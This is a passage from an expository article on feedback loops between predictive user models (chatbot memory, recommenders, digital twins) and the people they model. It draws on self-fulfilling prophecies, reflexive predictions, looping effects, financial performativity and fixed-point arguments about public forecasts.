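# Feedback loops between a predictive model and the person it models

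## What the loop between a person and a model of that person is

Many computer systems keep a model of each user, use it to predict what that person will do or want, and act on the prediction. If the action changes the person, and the next prediction uses data from the changed person, the person and the model form a feedback loop. The study of such loops began in social science, with forecasts and labels that change the people they are about, and now also covers recommender systems, adaptive interfaces and chatbots.

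An assistant with memory is an everyday example. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, describes a user planning a work trip to Singapore. In earlier chats, the user mentioned wildlife photography, a need for strong air-conditioning and a dislike of crowded bars. A background process condenses those chats into a stored summary. When the user asks for an itinerary, ChatGPT uses the summary and proposes a full day at the wildlife parks. Without the summary, it suggests the skyline, Chinatown and a choice of gardens or beach. After the trip, the process updates the entry "You're going to Singapore in July" to record that the trip has taken place.

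The loop could continue beyond OpenAI's example. A traveller who spent a day photographing birds may come home with questions about bird photographs, and those questions would strengthen the entry that produced the wildlife day. If the traveller had followed the generic plan instead, the next questions might have been about something else. The example illustrates a product and contains no data on whether anyone's tastes shift in this way.

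### The loop in symbols

Write $x_t$ for the person's state at step $t$ (preferences, beliefs, habits, attention), $m_t$ for the user model, which is whatever the system stores or computes about the person in order to predict behaviour, beliefs or wishes, and $a_t$ for the system's output. The system has no direct access to $x_t$. It receives only an observation $o_t$, such as a click or a message. One turn of the loop is then

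$$a_t = \pi(m_t), \qquad o_t = g(x_t, a_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = h(m_t, o_t).$$

The system produces an output based on its model, the person reacts, the output changes the person's state, and the system updates its model from what it has observed. Everything else in the person's life also enters $f$, but the equations omit it for brevity. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) uses this same form for the person's half of a recommender loop. For chatbots the order differs slightly, because the user speaks first. In *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026), a test of assistants' memory, the user's message and the current memory together determine both the reply and the next memory.

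*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a small numerical example of how recommendations change a viewer. Let $a_t$ be the quality of a recommended video and $x_t$ the viewer's attention span, which decays by half at each step and recovers with good videos: $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + a_t$. The viewer watches for a time $o_t = a_t x_t$. If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then drops to 0.5, watch time on the next video falls to 1. Attention then shrinks to 1.5, 1.25 and eventually 1, which brings watch time down to 0.5. A platform that judged the change by the first video would estimate that watch time had fallen by half, but it eventually falls by three quarters. The equations are illustrative and were not fitted to real viewers, but they show how a system can misjudge its own effect by treating the person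 as fixed.

### Secret predictions, single predictions and closed loops

A prediction is secret here when neither it nor anything done because of it reaches the person, as when a researcher seals a forecast of someone's vote in an envelope until after the election. In the notation, $f$ no longer depends on $a$. The model may keep learning about the person, but the person does not change because of it. Dean and colleagues consider a model of interaction with this property trivial, and their example is a viewer whose attention stays the same whatever the videos are like.

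Keeping a prediction from the person it describes does not prevent a feedback loop if someone else acts on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that alter their own targets, describes a bank whose scoring model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, and the extra burden can cause the default even if the applicant never sees the score.

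If the process ends with that one loan, the prediction has affected the person only once. It may have been self-fulfilling, or it may have been self-defeating, as when a hospital's forecast of readmission prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. In both cases $x$ changes under $a$, but no later output depends on the change.

In a closed loop, the system's output changes the person, and the person's changed behaviour changes the system's next output. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a recommender as a system that determines what users see, with users' reactions becoming new training data. Research has often modelled only part of this loop. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) points to earlier work on reducing bias in users' ratings that left out how recommended content changes preferences over repeated rounds.

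A loop can also run through a population or through one person. A bank that retrains its model on past defaults forms a loop with its borrowers as a group, but the model scores a borrower who never applies again only once. With a chatbot's memory or a personal video feed, the loop returns to the same person, sometimes within seconds.

### Why the speed of each side matters

Suppose that $x$ and $m$ are positions on a single scale, say how formal a person's writing is and how formal the assistant takes it to be, and that the assistant writes in the style its model indicates. At each step the model moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the person, and the person drifts a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the model. The gap between them shrinks by the factor $1-\alpha-\beta$ at every step, and they meet at

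$$\frac{\alpha x_0 + \beta m_0}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

The person therefore covers the share $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ of the original distance. With $\alpha = 0.45$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the person covers a tenth of it, and swapping the two rates raises that to nine tenths. The model ends up perfectly accurate in both cases, so its final accuracy doesn't show how far each side moved. If the rates add up to more than 1, the person and the model move past each other repeatedly before they settle.

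Designers of brain–computer interfaces face the same problem in systems messier than this toy. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of devices that turn neural activity into speech, reports that user and decoder usually adapt together, which can speed up learning but can also make the loop unstable. A decoder that updates too quickly may disrupt a strategy the user has only just learned. Slow updating causes problems too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who is back in California asks for a takeaway and gets suggestions for Singapore because the memory is out of date.

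### The forms a user model takes

A recommender typically models a user as a list of numbers. The classic method, matrix factorisation, gives each user $u$ a vector $p_u$ and each item $i$ a vector $q_i$, usually with 20 to 100 entries, and predicts the user's interest as the inner product $p_u^\top q_i$. De Pasquale and colleagues note that the system learns these dimensions from behaviour, so an entry need not correspond to a nameable trait such as a taste for horror films. Newer systems compute the vectors with neural networks but still represent users and items in a shared vector space.

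A chatbot's stored memory is usually text. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when such memories do harm, treats it as a set of statements about the user that the software places in the prompt before each new question. It cites ChatGPT as a system that extracts memories at every turn and Anthropic's Claude as one that does so at the end of a session. ChatGPT's memory can also draw on files and connected applications such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can correct the summary that ChatGPT shows them, but OpenAI says the summary is incomplete. Google added a comparable page to its Gemini assistant in November 2026, with headings such as important relationships and fitness, according to WAM's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026).

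A language model may also infer attributes of the user within a single conversation and store nothing afterwards. The evidence for this is weaker than it first looked. In 2024 researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, on the chat model Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes recovered users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the task with a classifier that used only the surface wording of the conversations, without a language model, and it scored 0.92 to 0.98. The users were role-played and their wording revealed these attributes, so the probes' accuracy doesn't establish that Llama had formed a model of the user, though it may well have. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), the language model Kimi was asked directly about users' backgrounds. It did better than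 always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency.

In an interface decoder, the user model is a rule for translating bodily signals into intended actions. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) represents the decoder of a muscle-controlled cursor as a matrix that turns electrical activity in the muscles into cursor velocity. The matrix implicitly predicts which cursor movement the person intends by each contraction.

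The most ambitious form is the digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines it as a model built from one individual's real responses to answer new questions as that individual would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and compared twin and human on 164 new outcomes in 19 pre-registered studies. The twins' accuracy averaged 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect, barely above the 0.746 for a persona built from 14 demographic facts. The language model alone scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the humans' at about 0.20, against 0.145 for the demographic personas, so the extra data did add some individual detail.

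Earlier studies reported much higher figures, up to 0.88, but they divided accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. A model can score high on this measure largely by predicting how most people reply. Similarly, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) concludes that low average error on personality questionnaires does not show that a model has captured the individual.

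A poor user model can still produce a feedback loop. The equations require that the output depend on $m$ and that the person change in response to the output, and a stereotype can meet both conditions.

### What it could mean for the boundary to disappear

The strongest claim about these loops is that, after enough turns, the boundary between the person and the system disappears. *On Observation and Identity Modeling*, an informal essay that a software developer published in March 2026, describes person and model adjusting to one another until "the origin point disappears" and the user stops noticing "where you end and the model begins". The developer comes close to saying that the model becomes part of who the user is. The evidence is the developer's own report that their typing had shifted towards shorter sentences and fewer hedges, and that a home-made detector had found patterns of reframing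 in the conversations. The developer never measured the detector's rate of false alarms, and openly admits that the essay also promotes their own software. Even if the report is accurate, the change in typing would show only that $x$ had moved, which might happen as a person gets used to any tool.

The essay's phrases make different claims, which need different evidence. Four senses of a lost boundary are worth keeping apart.

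The boundary is lost in the statistical sense when we can't tell prediction from influence using the data. This happens in the bank loan example if every high-risk applicant pays the higher rate, because the bank's records would look the same whether the score correctly predicted the defaults or the higher rate caused them. Losing the boundary in this sense doesn't imply that the scoring model has become part of the borrower's mind.

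In the dynamical sense, the boundary is lost when neither the person nor the system can be forecast without knowing the state of the other. A muscle-controlled cursor whose decoder keeps learning is an example. Waggoner proves that a common analysis of such experiments can return identical estimates for a user who adapts and a user who does not, so the statistical boundary can fail here too. Waggoner also proposes adding small random disturbances to the decoder, which could let an experimenter separate the user's response from the machine's effect while the two kept adapting to each other. The boundary would then be lost dynamically but not statistically. Every closed loop meets the dynamical sense in a weak form, but the equations above still give the person and the system separate states and rules. The stronger claim is that no such division describes the pair adequately.

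In the epistemic sense, the boundary is lost when the person cannot tell whose idea it was. For example, someone might borrow a phrase from a chatbot and a month later remember coining it, even if the chat log still records where it came from. This can happen after a single exchange, without a loop.

The constitutive sense is the most demanding because it requires the system to count as part of the person's mind, not merely as an aid to it. Some philosophers hold that things outside the body can be part of a mind, a thesis known as the extended mind. If they are right, a notebook that a person with failing memory consults all day might qualify. The person could still tell which facts came from the notebook, so the epistemic boundary would be intact.

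## Predictions and labels that change the people they describe

The sociologists and philosophers who first studied these loops developed four overlapping concepts: the self-fulfilling prophecy, the reflexive prediction, the looping effect and the performativity of theories. The concepts differ in what triggers the change (a false belief, an announced forecast, a classification or a theory in practical use) and in whether the change makes the description more or less accurate. *Reactivity in the human sciences* (Marchionni, Zahle and Godman, 2024) groups them all under "reactivity", meaning people's reactions to science that can affect its claims to knowledge. The separate names are still useful because a user model can change someone in one of these ways and not in the others.

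### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) explains it with an invented bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound, and much of its money is readily available. One Wednesday, factory workers who have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent queue to withdraw their savings. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and by the end of Thursday the withdrawals have made the bank insolvent.

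Even a solvent bank can fail in this way. Suppose a bank owes depositors 100, holds 40 in cash and has made loans worth 70 if borrowers repay on schedule, so its assets exceed its debts by 10. If every depositor wants to withdraw at once, the bank has to sell its loans in a hurry. If they sell for 70% of their value, they bring in 49, and the bank has a total of 89 to meet claims of 100. The people at the back of the queue lose money, so once a run has started it makes sense to join, even for someone who knows that the rumour was false.

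Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. In his example, a false rumour that a bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If the bank had been insolvent all along, the rumour would have been correct, not self-fulfilling. The two cases are hard to tell apart afterwards, and whoever spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof.

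In another of Merton's examples, a student convinced of failing an exam spends more time worrying than studying, and fails. He mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination, where the people described need not share the belief. White trade unionists believed that Black workers were strikebreakers by nature and kept them out of the unions. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were shut out of unions and many ordinary jobs took work from employers facing strikes. The unionists then cited this as a reason for the exclusion. Merton notes that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black members. That counts against a fixed disposition, although he doesn't check whether those industries differed in other ways.

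Merton discussed the opposite case in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy". It is now usually called a self-defeating prophecy, and the hospital's readmission forecast is an example. In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the legend in which a king abandons his baby son because an oracle has foretold that the son will kill him. The son grows up without knowing his father and kills him in a quarrel, taking him for a stranger. The king was trying to prevent this outcome, so people's intentions do not determine whether a prophecy fulfils or defeats itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, treats Popper's term as a new name for Merton's idea, but the term is broader because it also covers predictions that prevent what they foretell.

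### Reflexive predictions

Merton thought that such effects were unique to human affairs, because predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit in the way that the rumour altered the fate of the bank. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed in 1956 with an example that Harel (2026) quotes at length in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. A computer predicts that a homing missile will miss its target and sends this information to the missile as new instructions. The missile then changes course and hits the target. Grünbaum asked how this differs in principle from farmers who change their planting after a government forecast.

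Roger Buck took up the farmers in 1963. An agricultural economist foresees too much wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and turn their land over to other uses, so the glut never arrives and the price may even rise a little. Buck called a prediction reflexive if it meets four conditions, which Harel sets out:

1. The prediction would have had a different truth value if its "dissemination status", public or private, had been different.
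2. People needed it to have that status in order to form the beliefs on which they acted.
3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it.
4. Something about its being public or private, or about the consequences of this, was abnormal or unexpected.

The fourth condition excludes cases that nobody finds puzzling. For example, a timetable that lists a train at noon comes true partly because drivers act on it, as they are meant to.

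Buck replied to Grünbaum that the missile obeys orders and holds no beliefs, so it fails the second and third conditions. Grünbaum answered in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper “Reflexive Predictions”* (1963) that he had been criticising Merton's claim about human affairs. Buck then conceded that they had been addressing different questions. Buck's definition mentions social actors, so it could only lead to the conclusion that reflexive predictions need people. Grünbaum's missile shows that a prediction can alter its own outcome without a human audience, but not that the missile weighs the prediction and decides whether to believe it, as a farmer can.

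Scholars still disagree about whether the definition should include belief. In 1973 George Romanos proposed leaving it out and calling a prediction reflexive if the way someone words and spreads it helps make it true or false. Harel considers this too broad and gives the example of a researcher who predicts how many papers the open journals in a small field will publish. The forecast would have been one too high, but the researcher publishes it in one of those journals, which makes it correct even if nobody believes or reads it.

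Harel's definition requires that people believe the prediction, react because they believe it, and react strongly enough to change whether it succeeds. He drops Buck's question about what would have happened had the prediction stayed private, because nobody can observe that. Instead, he compares a period when a theory's predictions were accurate with a later one when they failed, once people believed them. Researchers can measure such a change, but it may have other causes. For example, a wheat forecaster might be wrong in the second period because of a drought.

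Matthew Kopec's weaker version, from 2011, requires only that spreading a prediction changes the probability of the predicted event. This version suits user models best because their predictions are probabilities. If a credit score of "60% likely to default" raises the true chance from 50% to 60%, it has affected the borrower even if he never defaults.

People can react to predictions that aren't about them. Harel's examples include an asteroid on course for Earth, which an engineer deflects after hearing the forecast, and the snow leopard, whose recovery he credits to conservationists who acted on predictions of its extinction. Both predictions come from natural science, so reactivity also occurs outside the social sciences. Harel concludes that reactivity requires agents who act on beliefs. He thinks humans are the only known examples at present, but he sees no reason in principle why an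 advanced AI system could not be one. Economists including Oskar Morgenstern, Herbert Simon, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a forecaster could allow for the reaction and still be right.

### Looping effects

Unlike a forecast about a single harvest, a classification stays in use while the people it describes keep changing. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. As Harel summarises it, people respond to being classified by embracing or resisting the label, and their response changes the kind of person the label describes. Experts then have to update what they know about that kind of person, and by the time they do, the new knowledge may already be changing people in turn.

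Hacking contrasted these "interactive" kinds with "indifferent" ones such as electrons. Similarly, Ortmann notes in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?* that classifying Pluto as a planet makes no difference to it.

Multiple personality, which American psychiatry's diagnostic manual renamed dissociative identity disorder in 1994, was one of Hacking's main cases. By his account, a few psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis around 1970, after some sensational cases, and more and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms their doctors expected. The early patients had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17. Clinicians came to treat a large number of personalities as typical, and therapists encouraged patients to reveal more. Clinicians also settled on childhood abuse as the cause, and patients then recovered memories that fitted the theory.

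The patients changed until the first description no longer fit them, so the experts revised it, and later patients then had a new description to fit. In each round, the classification becomes less accurate as patients change and more accurate when experts revise it. In Merton's bank example, by contrast, the process ended once a single false statement had become true.

Psychiatrists who regard the disorder as a genuine response to trauma can dispute Hacking's reading by saying that cases rose because clinicians learned to recognise a condition they had been missing. The number of diagnoses cannot show which explanation is right. The change in symptoms is better evidence for looping, because a condition that doctors had merely overlooked should have looked much the same once they noticed it. Even so, therapists might have found more personalities because they searched harder, not because patients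 had changed.

The sociologist Anthony Giddens used the term "double hermeneutic" for the wider two-way process in which social scientists interpret people who already interpret themselves, and those people can take up the scientists' concepts.

Hacking used looping to separate human kinds from the kinds that natural science studies. Rachel Cooper argued in 2004 that looping does not separate them, because feedback also occurs among non-human kinds. When doctors classify a bacterium as dangerous, they use antibiotics against it, and the strains that survive are resistant, so the classification has changed the bacteria. One can reply that patients, unlike bacteria, may know a good deal about how they are classified. Cooper accepted that ideas affect people in a way that they do not affect bacteria, but she saw no reason why this should stop a human kind from being a natural one, since natural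 kinds can change for many reasons, including people's ideas.

In 2010, Muhammad Ali Khalidi argued that interactive kinds also exist outside the human domain. He defined an interactive kind as one that people create or significantly modify once they have a concept of it and act on that concept. Dog breeding fits this definition. Breeders with an idea of a good sheepdog choose which animals to mate, later dogs come closer to that idea, and breeders then adjust their standard to the dogs they have.

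Looping therefore does not distinguish kinds of people from other kinds, as Hacking wanted it to. The change still comes about differently in people, because a patient can find a diagnosis insulting or a relief and act accordingly, whereas a sheepdog has no view of the breed standard. Looping also still matters in practice, since facts about a classified group may stop being true because of the classification.

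The warning is more serious in some cases than in others. In *Reflexivity and fragility*, Northcott (2022) argues that researchers should worry less about whether studying something changes it and more about "fragility", his term for relations that hold only now and then and are hard to predict. People who steadily live up to a label are part of a feedback loop, but a forecaster may still predict them very well. Fashions in slang may be unpredictable even if no expert has studied them.

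### Theories that make markets resemble them

The philosopher J. L. Austin observed that some utterances are actions: someone who says "I bet you sixpence" makes a bet and does not report one. The sociologists Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie borrowed his term "performative" for economics, which they thought had helped to create the markets it described. MacKenzie distinguished several grades of performativity, which Ortmann quotes:

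- In generic performativity, traders, regulators or others in the economy use a theory, model or other product of economics.
- In effective performativity, that use has an effect on economic processes.
- In Barnesian performativity, which MacKenzie named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, the use makes those processes more like the theory's depiction of them.
- In counterperformativity, the use makes them less like it.

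His best-known test case is a formula for pricing options, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 and to which Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, contributed. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price $K$ on a set date. For a share that pays no dividend, the formula gives the option's price as

$$C = S\,N(d_1) - K e^{-rT} N(d_2), \qquad d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r + \sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T}.$$

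Here $S$ is the current share price, $T$ the time left in years, $r$ the interest rate, $\sigma$ the share's volatility and $N$ the cumulative normal distribution. The argument is that a trader can reproduce the option's payoff by holding some of the share, borrowing money and adjusting both continuously, so the option should cost as much as this substitute. Otherwise someone could make a riskless profit from the difference. The argument assumes free and continuous trading, constant volatility and no sudden jumps in price.

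The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, just before the formula appeared in print. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo reported in 2003 that market prices were commonly 30% to 40% away from the formula in the first months, and that the average gap had fallen to about 2% by around 1980. For example, the formula gives a price of 3.99 for a three-month option with $S = K = 100$, no interest and 20% volatility. A price 40% higher would be 5.58, which matches the formula at 28% volatility. A price 2% higher would be 4.07.

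MacKenzie and Millo argue that the traders themselves closed the gap, which would make this a case of Barnesian performativity. Traders carried printed sheets of the formula's values onto the exchange floor, bought options priced below those values and sold options priced above them, and their trades pushed prices towards the formula's values.

The rival explanation is that the formula was right from the start and market prices became more accurate. Trading on a new exchange is expensive and participants are inexperienced, so prices start out wrong. As trading costs fell and restrictions on borrowing and short-selling eased, the market came closer to the conditions the formula assumes. MacKenzie and Millo describe many of these changes themselves, and attribute some of them to the theory, since it helped make options trading respectable.

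Both explanations predict the improved fit. A similar exchange whose traders had never seen the formula would help to decide between them, but there is no clean historical comparison. Both explanations can also be true. If the formula gave the right price and traders used it to correct wrong ones, they still made the market more like the theory by using it. MacKenzie's claim fails only if prices would have converged on the theory's predictions just as closely without the formula.

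In the stock-market crash of 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 fell by about 20% in a day. With annual volatility of 20%, one day's standard deviation is about 1.3%, so under the assumptions of the Black-Scholes formula a fall of that size should practically never happen. After the crash, options that pay out when the index drops far below its current level became expensive relative to the formula and stayed expensive. For example, when the index stands at 100 and volatility is 20%, the formula prices a three-month option to sell at 90 at 0.71. If buyers pay as though volatility were 28% for that option alone, it costs 1.73, and no single value of the volatility $\sigma$ fits all option prices any longer.

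So the formula did not describe option prices permanently, and traders' familiarity with it was not enough to keep prices in line. Someone who believes that the market simply improved can still reply that traders had now learned about a risk the formula leaves out. MacKenzie suggested that the use of option theory may have helped to destroy the conditions in which it had worked, which would be counterperformativity. Before the crash, many large investors followed portfolio insurance, a technique based on the theory that required them to sell as prices fell, and their selling may have deepened the crash. How much it contributed remains disputed.

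Ortmann questions the distinction between generic and effective performativity. Traders are part of the market, so when they switch to a new formula the market has already changed, and it is hard to see how use could be generic without also being effective. The contrast between Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity doesn't depend on this distinction. Van Basshuysen, in *Performative Power in Science*, adds that the same theory may change its subject a lot, a little or not at all, depending on its reach, its acceptance and its relevance to people.

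### Whether the person has to know about the label

Suppose a maths program stores the entry "weak at algebra" in a pupil's profile. Each of the notions describes a different possible consequence.

| Notion | What could happen to the pupil | Accuracy of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | The entry is wrong, but the program sets only easy exercises and the pupil falls behind | Rises |
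| Self-defeating prophecy | The entry prompts extra teaching and the pupil catches up | Falls |
| Reflexive prediction | The pupil reads a forecast of a poor grade, then gives up or works harder | Rises or falls |
| Looping effect | Pupils with the label develop new habits, and the designers have to redefine "weak" | Falls until they revise it |
| Performativity of a theory | The school sorts lessons by a theory of ability levels, and pupils' results come to cluster at those levels | Rises if Barnesian, falls if counterperformative |

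The row about the forecast is the only one in which the pupil needs to see the entry. In the others, the program or the school only has to treat the pupil differently. Merton's trade unionists likewise changed Black workers' lives by shutting them out, whatever the workers believed about themselves.

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson reported an experiment in which they told teachers to expect rapid progress from certain pupils, whom they had picked at random. They did not tell the pupils. Over the year, those pupils gained about four IQ points more than their classmates, mostly in the first two grades. Critics doubted that the test was reliable for children so young. In later studies, the effect was close to zero when teachers knew their pupils well before receiving the false information. A label can thus affect people who do not know about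 it, but probably less when whoever acts on it has better information about them.

On the stricter definitions, a hidden entry may not count as a reflexive prediction. Buck and Harel both require someone to believe the prediction. A teacher who reads the profile and assigns easier work meets that condition, even if the pupil never sees it. If the software selects the exercises without a human reader, the case is closer to Grünbaum's missile, and the answer depends on whether the program's use of a stored value amounts to belief. The harm to the pupil's algebra is the same in both cases. Kopec's definition requires the prediction to be spread, but doesn't specify whether passing the entry from one part of a program to another is enough.

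Looping begins with people's response to being classified, but Hacking did not require them to understand the classification. Institutions built around it can change people who don't. His example was children labelled "hyperactive", whose schools put them in classrooms with few distractions. A loop in Hacking's sense does require the category itself to change, which usually takes many pupils and someone who revises the definition. An ordinary profile update is not such a loop, because if the program changes one pupil from "weak at algebra" to "average", both categories keep the same meaning.

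A pupil who can read the entry may dispute it, take it to heart or deliberately answer questions wrongly to get easier homework, while a pupil who can't read it can react only to the exercises. Marchionni and colleagues describe a similar division in research on how people behave when they are studied. One school of thought counts a reaction as reactivity only if the participants know that someone is studying them, and another counts any effect the researcher did not intend.

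An experiment could measure the two routes separately by randomly varying whether pupils see the entry and whether the program uses it to choose exercises. Any change among pupils who see an entry that the program ignores would come from knowing the label, and any change among those who never see an entry that the program uses would come from the exercises it chose.

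## Whether a prediction told to the person can still come true

The maths program might also show the pupil a forecast, such as a 40% chance of passing the exam. If this worries the pupil into working harder, the chance may rise to 60%, making the forecast wrong. If the program shows 60% instead, the pupil may relax, and the chance falls to 50%. The program can only be right if it finds a figure that is still correct after the pupil has read it. Economists and philosophers have argued for about a century over whether such a figure exists.

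### Morgenstern's argument against public forecasts

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong (summarised in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). A forecaster who foresees how people will react can publish a revised figure, but they will react to that figure too.

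Morgenstern illustrated the difficulty with Sherlock Holmes, who takes a train from London to Dover to escape his enemy Moriarty. If Moriarty expects him in Dover, Holmes should get off at the station before. If Moriarty works this out, he will go to that station, and Holmes should stay on to Dover. Each further step reverses the answer, so the reasoning never reaches a final one.

An economic forecast does not necessarily have this problem. Holmes has only two stations to choose from, whereas a forecaster can raise or lower a figure by any amount, and a small change in the figure may change people's behaviour only slightly.

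### Forecasts that remain true once announced

Let $p$ be the share of the vote that a pollster predicts for a candidate, and $f(p)$ the share the candidate gets after voters hear the prediction. The prediction comes true if $f(p) = p$, in which case $p$ is called a fixed point. At least one fixed point exists whenever $f$ is continuous, which means that the outcome never jumps as the forecast gradually changes. In 1954, Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, used this property to answer Morgenstern.

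A graph shows why. The announced share $p$ runs along the bottom from 0 to 1, and the actual share $f(p)$ runs up the side on the same scale. Forecast and outcome agree on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of $f$ cannot start below the diagonal, because no candidate gets less than 0% of the vote, and it cannot end above the diagonal, because no candidate gets more than 100%. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. In symbols, $f(p) - p$ is at least 0 when $p = 0$ and at most 0 when $p = 1$, so if $f$ is continuous, $f(p) - p$ must equal 0 for some $p$ from 0 to 1.

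A forecast of several parties' shares or several prices needs a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Under this theorem, any continuous rule that maps a closed, bounded and convex region into itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

Suppose voters like to back a winner, and a candidate's support is $0.3 + 0.5p$ when the pollster announces a forecast of $p$. If the pollster announces 50%, the candidate gets 55%, and if the pollster announces 80%, the candidate gets 70%. The forecast comes true only when $p = 0.3 + 0.5p$, which gives $p = 0.6$, or 60%.

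Voters might instead feel sorry for a candidate who is behind. If support is $0.8 - 0.5p$, the only correct forecast is $0.8/1.5$, or about 53%. A pollster who first announced 80%, then announced each result as the next forecast, would see results of 40%, 60%, 50%, 55% and 52.5%, gradually approaching 53%. The pupil's reactions lie on the same line, so the program should have shown a 53% chance of passing. Repeated correction works here because each error is half the size of the one before. If support were $1 - p$, a pollster who started at 60% would alternate between 60% and 40% without ever reaching the correct forecast of 50%.

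The slope of the line is uncertain for real voters. In a survey experiment reported in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?*, people became more likely to vote for a party when they learned that it was gaining in the polls, while sympathy for losing parties had no detectable effect. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies differ over how strong the two effects are. A fixed point exists whatever the slope, since it requires only continuity.

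An S-shaped response can have several fixed points. Suppose that many people will support a candidate only if enough others seem likely to, and that

$$f(p) = 0.1 + 2.4p^2 - 1.6p^3.$$

The curve meets the diagonal three times, at about 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85. If the pollster announces 15%, the candidate loses heavily, and if the pollster announces 85%, the candidate wins easily. Either forecast would be right, so even a pollster who cares only about accuracy decides the election by choosing between them. The middle forecast is unstable. Announcing 51% produces a result of 51.2%, and if the pollster kept updating the forecast to match the latest result, it would rise to about 85%.

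Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, cautiously restated the conclusion, saying that in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves, at least one correct prediction exists in principle. The forecaster must still know $f$ to calculate it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when traders in a market economy face uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

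### When the response jumps

The philosopher Michael Scriven doubted that real electorates always respond continuously to forecasts. His *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) describes voters who desert a candidate once a forecast shows that candidate winning. Suppose that 54% of the electorate would vote for the candidate after any forecast of 50% or less, but that supporters making up 8% of the electorate would switch sides after any higher forecast. The graph is then a level line at 54% over the left half of the square and another at 46% over the right half. The diagonal passes through the gap between them, so no forecast comes true. If only 3% of the electorate switched, the candidate would still get 51% of the vote, and a forecast of 51% would be correct.

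A defender of Simon can reply that voters would not all switch at exactly the same figure. Suppose the candidate loses the 8 points evenly as the forecast rises from 49.5% to 50.5%. The curve is now continuous and meets the diagonal at exactly 50%, so a correct forecast exists. But the curve is so steep that a pollster who misses this forecast by a tenth of a point may name the wrong winner. If the pollster announces 50.1%, the candidate gets 49.2% and loses.

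In an electorate of a million, each change of mind moves the result by only a millionth, so a smooth curve is often a fair approximation. One person's yes-or-no choice has no crowd to smooth it. Consider a contrarian who does some act A on hearing that A is less likely than not, and otherwise refrains. If $p$ is the announced probability of A, the actual probability is

$$f(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p < 0.5, \\ 0 & \text{if } p \ge 0.5. \end{cases}$$

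The contrarian's chance of doing A is always 0% or 100%, so only those two announcements could be right, but the contrarian does A when told 0% and doesn't when told 100%. A less resolute contrarian, whose chance of doing A falls steadily from 100% to 0% as the announced figure rises, has a fixed point at 50%, where the announcement matches the actual chance. So stubbornness rules out a correct announcement only if the contrarian's behaviour also switches abruptly at some figure.

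A forecaster can be right on average even against the abrupt contrarian by randomising. Each time, the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to announce a 0.49 or 0.51 probability that the contrarian will do A. The contrarian does A after hearing 0.49 and refrains after hearing 0.51. Over many trials, the announced probabilities average 0.50, and the contrarian does A half the time.

Whether these forecasts count as accurate depends on how closely someone checks their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A checker who puts all forecasts between 0.45 and 0.55 into one group will find no fault. A checker who separates the two figures will find that A always happened after 0.49 and never after 0.51. More generally, let a test give weight $c(p)$ to the error made after announcement $p$, and let $y$ be 1 if the contrarian does A and 0 otherwise.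 The average weighted error is

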